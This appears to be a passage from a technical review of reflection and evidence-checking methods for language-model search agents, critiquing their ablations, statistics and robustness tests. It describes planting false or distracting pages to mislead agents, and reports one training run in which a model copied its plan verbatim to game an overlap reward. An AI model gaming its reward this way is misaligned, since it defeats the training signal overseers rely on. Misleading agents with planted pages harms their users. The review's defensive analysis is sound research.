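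The claim that RE-Searcher had the best results of its time is also doubtful, because Fu and colleagues' table omits AutoRefine, which appeared about four months earlier. Liang and colleagues report that AutoRefine averages 40.5% at 3 billion parameters and 45.5% at 7 billion, starting from base models. Their own full method, in which the agent also learns from its shortest successful searches, reaches 44.0% and 48.2%.

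### What the ablations removed

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. In their ablation, Fu and colleagues trained RE-Searcher without the reward for sound reflections and rewarded only the answer and the format.

During training, this version's reflection score hovered around 0.5, while with the reward it settled at a higher level. Fu and colleagues interpret 0.5 as nearly random judgement. An agent that always wrote "True" would also score 0.5 if half of its results met their goals, and its reflections would be just as useless. The reward clearly taught the agent to agree with GPT-4o-mini, which judged the reflections. But the same model supplied both the reward and the score, so people would need to check a sample to establish how often the reflections were correct.

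The effect on answers was uneven:

| Question set | Without the reflection reward | With it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 42.0% | 43.1% | +1.1 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.4% | 47.6% | +6.2 points |
| MuSiQue | 18.3% | 19.7% | +1.4 points |
| Bamboogle | 41.1% | 48.0% | +6.9 points |

The Bamboogle gain is about nine questions. If the two scores came from separate samples of 125, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±12 points, and although comparing the agents question by question would narrow it, Fu and colleagues don't publish what is needed to do that. (A score of 41.1% isn't possible in a single run of 125 questions, because 51 right answers give 40.8% and 52 give 41.6%. The figure may be an average over several evaluations.)

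These scores come from a subset of the questions. Fu and colleagues used another team's selection, which contained 3,197 questions in their earlier analysis. That total fits 512 questions from each of the six larger sets plus all of Bamboogle. If that is the breakdown, the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA has an interval of about ±6 points before accounting for pairing, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

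In a second ablation, which covers all seven sets, the reward made little difference. Removing it lowered the average from 39.7% to 38.9%, and removing the format reward lowered it almost as much, to 39.0%. A drop of 0.8 points could easily come from random variation between training runs. When Liang and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter agent three times from different random seeds, its average varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so two runs of an identical method would often differ by a point.

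Fu and colleagues don't state which model size they used in either ablation. The scores in the first ablation are similar to those of the larger RE-Searcher, and the scores in the second are similar to those of the smaller one. If both ablations used the same model, the multi-search gains would be consistent with the small overall gain only if the reward also lowered scores on TriviaQA and PopQA by about 5 points each. A more likely explanation is that the reward helped the larger model more, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

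#### The comparison that is missing

Every agent in these ablations still states goals and writes reflections. The experiments compare trained reflections with untrained ones, but none compares an agent that reflects with one that doesn't.

A bad check may be worse than none. An agent whose verdicts are close to random will often write "False" after a good result and search again, or write "True" after a poor one and move on. The reflection reward might then only offset harm caused by the reflection step itself. The published scores are consistent with that possibility. On the four multi-search sets, RE-Searcher averaged 35.7% without the reflection reward and 39.6% with it, while Liang and colleagues' plain agent averaged 38.4%. These figures come from different training runs and partly different questions, so the comparison is not conclusive.

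A direct test would train four agents from the same starting model, all with the same search limit, answer reward and number of training steps:

| | No reflection | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stated goal | Plain agent | Compares results with the user question |
| Stated goal | Writes a goal but never checks it | RE-Searcher |

The researchers would also have to rewrite the demonstrations for each agent, or the models would learn the steps left out of that agent by imitation. Liang and colleagues found that results varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between seeds at 7 billion parameters. With that variation and three training runs of each agent, the test could detect differences in the average of a little over one point.

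#### Evidence from agents that plan first

The closest evidence on stated goals comes from *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Its agent, PL-Search, splits the user's question into an ordered list of sub-questions before its first search, then works through the list. RE-Searcher writes each goal just before searching for it, so the two methods are related but not the same.

Qian and colleagues compared PL-Search with AutoRefine, which summarises evidence after each search but writes no plan, on 12 models from three families. PL-Search scored higher with all 12 on the multi-search sets, by 5.3 points on average. AutoRefine's training failed on one model, and without that model the average gain is 4.1 points. Scores on single-search questions were mostly close, as one would expect if the benefit comes from keeping track of several steps.

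The results are impressively consistent across models, but planning isn't the only difference between PL-Search and AutoRefine. PL-Search also learned from 4,500 demonstrations, and AutoRefine had none. When Qian and colleagues removed only the reward for following the plan, multi-search scores fell by 1.7 and 2.5 points on two 3-billion-parameter models. The agents without this reward could still write plans, as in RE-Searcher's ablation.

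Qian and colleagues' failed training runs show that a goal in an agent's output is poor evidence that the goal is guiding the search. One model learned to produce plans in the correct format, but its later reasoning was generic and ignored the sub-questions. In another run, the reward measured how many words the reasoning shared with the plan. The model began to copy the plan word for word, and training collapsed after about 90 steps. They prevented this by giving full reward for any overlap above 25%, so that further copying earned nothing.

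### Stability between clean runs

Fu and colleagues also compared the agents' random-right shares over two clean runs. The larger RE-Searcher's share was 8.74%, close to GPT-4o's 8.32%. Search-R1's was up to 3.01 points higher than RE-Searcher's, or about 11.75%. The share for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained only on the demonstrations was 8.35 points higher than RE-Searcher's, or about 17.1%.

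If these figures come from the same 3,197 questions, the gap between RE-Searcher and GPT-4o is well within sampling error. The gap between RE-Searcher and Search-R1 is about twice its margin of error, so those two agents probably differ in stability.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied whatever the reward, so the comparison with the demonstration-only model is weak evidence about reflection. Search-R1 is the better comparison because it was also trained with reinforcement learning. But RE-Searcher and Search-R1 differ in their demonstrations, rewards and output format, and a plain GRPO agent as accurate as RE-Searcher might be just as stable.

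A low random-right share is good only if accuracy is high, because an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time has a share of zero. RE-Searcher still does well when accuracy is taken into account. Its baseline flip rate is about 4.4% and its accuracy is 44.9%, so it loses about 10% of its right answers on a rerun, compared with 14% for the Search-R1 that started from a base model.

### Changing one word in the first query

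In the disturbance test, GPT-4o-mini altered the agent's first query by removing a random word, adding one, or replacing one with a synonym. The agent then continued normally, and Fu and colleagues measured the proportion of answers that went from right to wrong.

This proportion was 8.57 points lower for RE-Searcher than for Search-R1 of the same size. The 3-billion-parameter RE-Searcher also did better than the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1, so model size can't explain the result. The larger RE-Searcher did about as well as GPT-4o.

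Some of the 8.57 points must come from ordinary variation. Search-R1 changes its answers more often even when its queries are unaltered, and Fu and colleagues don't report subtracting those changes. Their stability figures allow a rough estimate of the effect, but the estimate depends on whether the percentages are of all questions or only of those the agent first answered correctly. The paper describes them as a proportion of "instances", which could mean either.

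| Percentages taken of | Ordinary flips, RE-Searcher | Ordinary flips, Search-R1 | Gap due to ordinary variation | What remains of 8.57 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 4.4% | 5.9% | 1.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Right answers, if Search-R1's accuracy is 43.1% | 9.7% | 13.6% | 3.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Right answers, if Search-R1's accuracy is 38.5% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 5.5 points | 3.0 points |

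The last two rows differ because Fu and colleagues don't make clear which version of Search-R1 they disturbed.

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The same agents, questions and settings produced the stability and disturbance results.
- Search-R1's random-right share exceeds RE-Searcher's by the full 3.01 points. The paper gives this as a maximum, so the true correction could be smaller.
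- Accuracy on the test questions was close to the benchmark averages.
- The disturbance added new flips to the ordinary ones without preventing any.
- The 8.57 is a difference in percentage points. If it is a relative reduction, the gap in points is much smaller, and ordinary variation could explain all of it.

Sampling error adds perhaps 2 or 3 points either way, depending on the denominator and on how many questions the test used, which the paper doesn't state. RE-Searcher still has a clear advantage in the first row, but the 3 points that remain in the last row could be due to chance. A second clean run of each agent on the same questions would have removed most of this guesswork.

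#### How far the result supports the method

RE-Searcher probably copes better than Search-R1 with a damaged first query. Two of the three estimates leave a sizeable gap, and the result agrees with the stability test. It is also expected from the design, since the goal keeps words that a damaged query has lost. A developer who expects clumsy queries would have good reason to choose RE-Searcher over Search-R1.

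It is less certain that the goal and the check are responsible. An agent that makes more searches depends less on its first one, and RE-Searcher's reward adds 0.1 for every search followed by a sound reflection. Fu and colleagues don't report how many searches each agent made. If RE-Searcher averaged four and Search-R1 two, the extra searches alone might explain the gap. A tester could check this by giving both agents the same number of searches, or by comparing only runs in which both made the same number.

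The trajectories would provide more direct evidence. If the check works, the agent should write "False" more often after a damaged query, change the query in response, and then find the right page. Fu and colleagues show one run where this happened but don't count how often it did.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) offers a simple way to count the middle step. It compares each query with the previous one by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two. A score of 0.85 or more counts as a repeat, and a score below 0.25 counts as a change of direction. Going from *Alan Turing university* to *Alan Turing doctorate university* scores 0.75, since three of the four words are shared, so it counts as adding a constraint. Agents in the study that repeated queries more often were less accurate, with a rank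 correlation of −0.83. The study covered few agents, and the correlation doesn't prove that repeating queries caused the errors. Still, an agent that writes "False" and then sends almost the same query is not making use of its reflection.

### Conditions the test left out

The test disturbed only the first query. That is a large part of the run for a small agent answering HotpotQA-style questions, since Liang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agents averaged about two searches per question. More recent agents search far more on hard questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* reported averages ranging from 10.6 rounds of search for GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent, to 31.8 for gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate. Changing one word at the start of such a run would disturb it much less. A change halfway through could do more harm,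 because the agent has fewer searches left and may already have accepted a wrong intermediate answer. A fuller test would disturb a randomly chosen query and report the results by its position in the run.

Fu and colleagues didn't plant false pages, so it remains unknown how RE-Searcher handles a page that meets its goal but is wrong. Rousseau and colleagues didn't include RE-Searcher in DeepStress. Some of the agents they tested responded to irrelevant results by putting exact phrases in quotation marks, and to disreputable sources by searching for better ones, while others hardly changed their queries. If someone repeats that test with RE-Searcher, it would be worth measuring how its queries change after each kind of result. An agent with a working goal check should adapt to irrelevant pages, but nothing in RE-Searcher's training would teach it to adapt to disreputable ones.

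The benchmarks used a fixed local collection, so the results also don't cover live search, with its changing rankings, advertising and outages. Accuracy may still carry over reasonably well. When Liang and colleagues trained and tested their plain agent with Google instead of Wikipedia, its score on multi-search questions rose from 36.7% to 37.2%. They didn't disturb any queries, so this result doesn't measure robustness.

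The models are also old. RE-Searcher uses Qwen2.5, and the strongest model in the comparison is GPT-4o, both from 2024. Newer models may need less help. With plain GRPO training, Liang and colleagues' agent built on the newer Qwen3-4B averaged 45.3%, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter RE-Searcher. Fu and colleagues also observed that GPT-4o often recovered from misleading results without any training in goals or reflections. Current frontier models may recover so reliably that requiring a goal and verdict adds computation without improving results, or they may use goals and verdicts better than a small model can. No one has tested either possibility with this method.

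### Later work on the same idea

As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated RE-Searcher. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues include it in their main comparisons or repeat the disturbance test. Qian and colleagues leave adversarial and changing search results for future work.

Other teams have trained agents to check themselves in different ways. *WebSeer* also combines reinforcement learning with self-reflection, but to support longer searches. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), the agent answers, reflects on its answer, and searches for more information before answering again. Liang and colleagues list this agent's average scores as 41.4% at 3 billion parameters and 46.0% at 7 billion, both from base models. These are slightly higher than RE-Searcher's scores, so self-reflection is compatible with good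 accuracy, but the agents' training was not matched, so the difference can't be attributed to either kind of reflection.

*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) has a better-controlled comparison. During training, a judge checks whether the agent's intermediate conclusions are reliable. It is given the original question and a reference conclusion, while RE-Searcher's judge is given neither. All three agents started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and shared training and search settings. The new method got 69.3% of answers right with 1.64 searches per question, compared with 67.2% and 1.76 for the next-best agent, HiPRAG. (An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer, so these scores aren't comparable with exact-match scores.) The result suggests that checking conclusions against known facts during training can improve accuracy without extra searches.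 The comparison used undisturbed questions, so the effect of such checks on robustness is still unknown.

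## Choosing among other checks on evidence

RE-Searcher judges search results after the model has read them. Some other systems check before the agent opens a page, which can keep bad text out of the context. Others check once the agent has an answer, which can catch mistakes from any earlier step, including errors in the agent's own reasoning. The simplest option is to change only the agent's instructions.

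### Before reading: choosing pages from previews

Most search agents read the top few results whether or not they are useful. *SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose which results to read.

1. The search tool returns ten candidates.
2. The software shows a preview of each, up to 60 tokens long, with the title and the stretch of text that shares the most words with the query.
3. The model picks the candidates worth reading, given what it has already found. It can pick any number, including none.
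4. The software adds the full text of those candidates to the context.

This method works with an existing model and needs no training. The main experiment used QwQ-32B on 500 questions from each of five question sets and all 125 questions from Bamboogle.

| Agent | Exact match, average | Full passages read per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 35.4% | 0 |
| Simple loop, top three results | 37.5% | 7.7 |
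| Simple loop, model decides how far down the list to read | 36.9% | 7.7 |
| Simple loop with SEEDS | 41.6% | 3.1 |
| Search-o1 | 42.5% | 30.2 |
| Search-o1 with SEEDS | 43.3% | 12.6 |

SEEDS raised the score of the simple loop by about four points but barely changed that of Search-o1, which already condenses each page before using it. With a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, adding SEEDS to Search-o1 raised scores by about a point on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, lowered the score by 1.4 points on Natural Questions and made no difference on HLE. The agent still read 44% to 61% fewer pages, which is the main reason to use previews with a strong model.

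The savings are smaller than they look because Liu and colleagues leave previews out of their token counts. In the simple loop, SEEDS read 528 tokens of full passages per question, compared with 1,267 for the agent that decided how far down to read. But SEEDS also made two searches per question, each returning ten previews of up to 60 tokens. That adds as many as 1,200 tokens, so SEEDS may have read more text in total. The passages in this collection are only about 100 words long, so a preview is a large part of each one. Previews make more sense on the live web, where pages are longer and SEEDS cut the pages fetched per question from 27.8 to 8.3.

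A shorter preview might work just as well. On the four question sets where the researchers compared designs, titles alone averaged 44.2% and the longer previews averaged 44.0%.

#### Adding distractors

To test robustness, Liu and colleagues kept every candidate passage that contained the answer and replaced a growing share of the others with passages on the same topic from further down the ranking.

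| Agent | Unchanged | 30% replaced | 50% replaced | 80% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model decides how far down to read | 36.9% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 33.4% |
| Top three results | 37.5% | 38.2% | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| All ten results | 35.3% | 36.0% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| SEEDS | 41.6% | 42.1% | 42.3% | 42.9% |

SEEDS opened fewer than 8% of the added distractors and lost no accuracy. Most of the changes in the table are small enough to be sampling error, which is about two points either way for each average. The agent that read all ten results also did slightly better when 80% of them were replaced. The new passages had ranked lower for the query, so they may have been less distracting than the ones they replaced.

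This experiment did not test the harder cases. It never removed an available answer from the list, so it did not show whether the agent would open nothing and then search again or abstain, as it should when no candidate is useful. It also included no planted false pages. A false page written to answer the question would probably have a convincing preview, since the software picks the text that best matches the query.

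Rejecting a page also doesn't remove its preview from the context. In the lazy-grounding study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes gave the neighbouring answer even though it rarely opened a planted page, so previews alone can probably mislead an agent.

Liu and colleagues used a text match to decide whether a passage "contains the answer", which they acknowledge can miss passages needed for an intermediate step. For the question about when Turing's university was founded, a passage on his doctorate at Princeton doesn't contain "1746", so the test could have replaced it. The model also answered 35.4% of the questions without searching, so many of its right answers could have stayed right even if every page had been useless. Running the test on BrowseComp-Plus would largely rule out answers from memory.

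### After reading: extracting facts and naming what is missing

An agent can have the right page in its context and overlook the sentence it needs. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Searcher*, train an agent to go through each set of results using the words of its own query. It splits the query into short parts, such as people, actions and dates, and writes down what the results state about each part. It then chooses one of three verdicts:

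| Verdict | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| Sufficient | Answer the question |
| Insufficient | Search for the missing fact |
| Mismatched | Work out why the search failed and add a constraint to the query |

Unlike RE-Searcher's "True" or "False", the middle verdict can record a partial success, and the written facts show what is still missing.

The model first learned the format from 1,617 examples written with the help of a larger model, Qwen3-Max. Only 179 of them showed a mismatched search, and only 212 showed an insufficient one. The model then went through reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO that branches from the middle of a run and compares the continuations. This gives more information about which step helped than comparing only whole runs.

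A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0.3. The agent lost 0.1 for breaking the format. Wrong answers also lost 0.1 if the agent had searched only once, and another 0.1 if the answer didn't appear among its extracted facts. The last penalty discourages unsupported guesses. Unfortunately, it also means that after two well-formatted searches, an agent that copies a false claim from a page earns 0.3, while one that writes "I don't know" earns 0.2.

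With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, R2-Searcher averaged 38.1% on the usual seven question sets, and AutoRefine averaged 35.2% in the same experiment. AutoRefine had no demonstrations, so we can't credit the gain to the check alone. Liang and colleagues list AutoRefine at 40.5% for the same model size, which suggests that the version in this experiment was weaker than it could have been. Zhang and colleagues write that their ablations confirm that matching retrieval to reasoning is important.

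Their other measurements give some idea of where the gain came from. They counted a search as successful if the results contained the reference answer, and the reasoning as successful if that answer also reached the extracted facts and the final answer at least partly matched it. R2-Searcher's success rates were 58.0% for search and 43.3% for reasoning, each about 8% higher than AutoRefine's in relative terms. For both agents, the reasoning rate was about 75% of the search rate, so R2-Searcher found the answer more often but overall was no better at using it. On multi-search questions, its reasoning rate improved more than its search rate (17.4% against 12.0%), so extracting facts may help there.

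### After an answer: checking it with new searches

*WebSeer* trains an agent to check its answer by searching again. Its demonstrations include mistakes and recoveries, which He, Yang and colleagues produced as follows:

1. A large model, Qwen3-235B, searches and proposes an answer.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, searches for evidence and judges whether the answer is correct.
3. The software compares this verdict with the reference answer. It keeps accurate verdicts and retries inaccurate ones up to ten times.
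4. If the model has accurately rejected a wrong answer, it tries the question again with the earlier attempt in its context.
5. The software saves the run once the model has found the right answer and confirmed it.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the agent can submit up to 20 answers to a question. After each wrong answer, it receives an F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The reward for a correct answer shrinks with each attempt. In the final evaluation, the agent can submit only one answer and gets no feedback.

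The ablations used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and two question sets, HotpotQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA has short factual questions. A language model graded the answers.

| Training | HotpotQA | Tool calls | SimpleQA | Tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 68.8% | 13.4 | 76.2% | 10.8 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO with one answer per run | 67.3% | 7.4 | 76.0% | 6.2 |
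| Demonstrations, then repeated answers with feedback | 70.9% | 7.9 | 78.9% | 8.6 |
| Repeated answers with feedback, no demonstrations | 0% | None valid | 0% | None valid |

Allowing repeated answers added 3.6 points on HotpotQA and 2.9 on SimpleQA. With 512 questions in each set, both differences are within the margin of error for separate samples, though they point the same way. The last row shows that the model couldn't produce valid tool calls without demonstrations. It's unclear whether the demonstrations had to contain reflections, because the researchers didn't try ones in which the model answered correctly the first time.

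Model size made a larger difference. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations raised the 14-billion-parameter model's HotpotQA score by 5.9 points but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's by the same amount. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points on HotpotQA but gained 8.1 on SimpleQA. All three went from three or four tool calls per question to between 9 and 13. Reinforcement learning then made the two smaller models unstable, and they produced repetitive text and broken tool calls. A developer with a small model would have good reason to avoid this method.

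Searching again can help when an agent reads too much into a search summary. In one example, the task was to find which hand each of the first five picks in the 1998 baseball draft batted with. An untrained 14-billion-parameter agent read in a summary that J. D. Drew was a right fielder, which is a fielding position, and concluded that he batted right-handed. It also stopped looking for another player, Jeff Austin, after one poor search. WebSeer opened pages to check what the summaries suggested, mentioned the draft in its query for Austin, and answered correctly for all five players.

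Nobody appears to have tested WebSeer with planted pages. A second search should help if the false claim appears on one page and accurate pages are easy to find. If the false page ranks first for most wordings of the question, the second search may return the same page, and the agent may treat it as confirmation. Developers could reduce this risk by excluding sites the agent has already used from the second search.

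### By instruction alone

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple defence against lazy grounding. They instructed GPT-5-mini to keep the original question and its conditions fixed, and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. They ran the same 100 xbench questions with both prompts, three times per condition.

| Result with planted pages | Original prompt | Constraint-checking prompt |
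| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 52.0% | 53.7% |
| Neighbouring answer | 20.7% | 14.3% |
| Any other result | 27.3% | 32.0% |

The prompt cut adoption of the neighbouring answer by 6.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.0, so the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to about twice as large. Accuracy without planted pages was nearly the same with both prompts (64.0% and 64.3%).

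The last row of the table is 100% minus the first two rows. It grew by 4.7 points, while right answers grew by only 1.7. The prompt therefore seems to have made the agent better at rejecting the planted answer but not much better at finding the right one. If the agent abstained in some of those extra cases, that would still be an improvement, but Zhang and colleagues don't report abstentions separately.

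The adoption rate fell from 19.3% to 11.4% on questions the agent had answered correctly in clean runs, and from 23.1% to 19.6% on the rest. The instruction may work best when the agent can find better evidence. It adds only some extra text to each run, so it is worth trying before any training, but these results come from one model and one benchmark.

### Whether reflection needs its own reward

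Developers of these agents disagree about whether a model needs specific training to judge evidence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, report that it doesn't. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and no demonstrations. The reward was the answer's F1 score, or 0.1 if the answer was completely wrong but correctly formatted. They write that reflection and self-correction emerged during training without being rewarded.

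Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that RE-Searcher's verdicts stayed close to chance unless they rewarded accurate ones. *ReSeek* (2025) similarly argues that a reward for the final answer gives too little guidance about the steps leading to it. It adds a separate action in which the agent judges its progress during a run.

These findings are compatible because they concern different things. Chen and colleagues describe behaviour, such as an agent noticing a failed search and trying again, whereas Fu and colleagues measured whether a required one-word verdict agreed with GPT-4o-mini. An agent could make sensible decisions in its reasoning and still give an unreliable verdict, since an answer-only reward does not depend on the verdict. This would explain why removing the reflection reward lowered RE-Searcher's average accuracy so little.

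The accuracy figures also suggest that an answer reward can be quite effective. ReSearch's 7-billion-parameter agent scored 43.5% on HotpotQA and 47.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, almost identical to RE-Searcher's 43.7% and 47.3%. ReSearch did better on MuSiQue, which it had trained on, and worse on Bamboogle. It came out six months before RE-Searcher but isn't in Fu and colleagues' comparison. The two agents were trained under different conditions, though, so the similar scores aren't conclusive. Chen and colleagues also didn't damage any queries in these benchmark tests, so the tests don't measure robustness, for which RE-Searcher has its best evidence.

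R2-Searcher and WebSeer use demonstrations to teach their models to reflect. The reward depends on the model's answer and some features of the run, but not on whether its reflections are accurate. This avoids needing a judge to score reflections during reinforcement learning, but it relies on a stronger model to write good demonstrations.

A reward for checking can also use labels that come with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained a version of SEEDS on Qwen2.5-7B with a bonus for the first time it opened each useful page and a small penalty for opening useless ones. For HotpotQA, they identified useful pages from the benchmark's list of supporting articles, so pages needed for an intermediate step also counted. During training, the share of useful previewed pages that the agent opened rose from 42% to 88%, and the share of opened pages that were useful rose from 35% to 46%. It is unclear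 how much the bonus contributed to these gains, because there was no version trained only on answers for comparison.

A fair test would train agents from the same model with and without a reflection reward, then give them the same search results, which people had labelled as meeting or not meeting a goal. Testers would compare how well the agents' verdicts match the labels and check whether each next step fits the verdict. An agent that writes "True" and then searches for the same fact again may have judged the results correctly in its reasoning but put the wrong verdict in its tags.

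### When the check repeats the mistake

One objection to all of these methods is that a model that misreads a page is likely to misjudge it when checking, too. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a paper cited in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, makes a general form of this objection in its title. For search agents, the strength of the objection depends on how often the first reading and the check fail on the same pages.

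A check helps less when it repeats the agent's mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent misreads 20 of every 100 pages and a check catches 80% of mistakes. If the check's failures are unrelated to the agent's, four mistakes remain. But if the same model does the checking and repeats its misreading on 15 of the 20 pages, the check can catch only 80% of the other five, so 16 mistakes remain. A developer who measured the check on another model's mistakes would expect it to work far better than it does.

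Some of the evidence fits this objection. In the SearchGEO test of planted product claims, models rated their own misled answers as more credible than a separate model did. WebSeer's demonstrations come from a model checking its own answers, but the researchers discarded bad verdicts using reference answers, which a deployed agent doesn't have. In DeepStress, AutoRefine's summaries didn't lead it to abstain when every page was irrelevant. DR Tulu's written reasoning prevented wrong answers in the same study, but partly because it left more runs unfinished.

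The objection is weaker when the check uses information that the first reading lacked. WebSeer's check can find a new page. The constraint-checking prompt has the model reread the exact wording of the question, which may be enough to expose a wrong date. R2-Searcher rereads the same results, so it can catch an oversight but has little evidence to refute a false claim. Using a different model as the checker may also help, although two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

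A tester can measure the problem directly by collecting pages that the agent has misread and pages it has read correctly, then asking the same model and a different one to check both groups. The tester can then compare the share of misread pages each checker catches and how often it rejects a correct reading. Both rates matter because a checker that rejects everything would catch every mistake but leave the agent searching until it ran out of budget.

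The table lists the check with the most direct evidence for each type of failure, and an untested combination that seems worth trying.

| Failure | Check with direct evidence | Untested combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A damaged search query | RE-Searcher's goal check, though its extra searches may explain the benefit | R2-Searcher's "mismatched" verdict |
| Distractors alongside a page with the answer | SEEDS | R2-Searcher's fact extraction |
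| True evidence for a nearby question | Constraint-checking prompt, with a modest effect | RE-Searcher with the question's conditions copied into each goal |
| A false page that answers the question directly | None of these | WebSeer's second search, excluding sites already used |
| No useful page at all | None of these | SEEDS choosing no pages, with a reward for abstaining |
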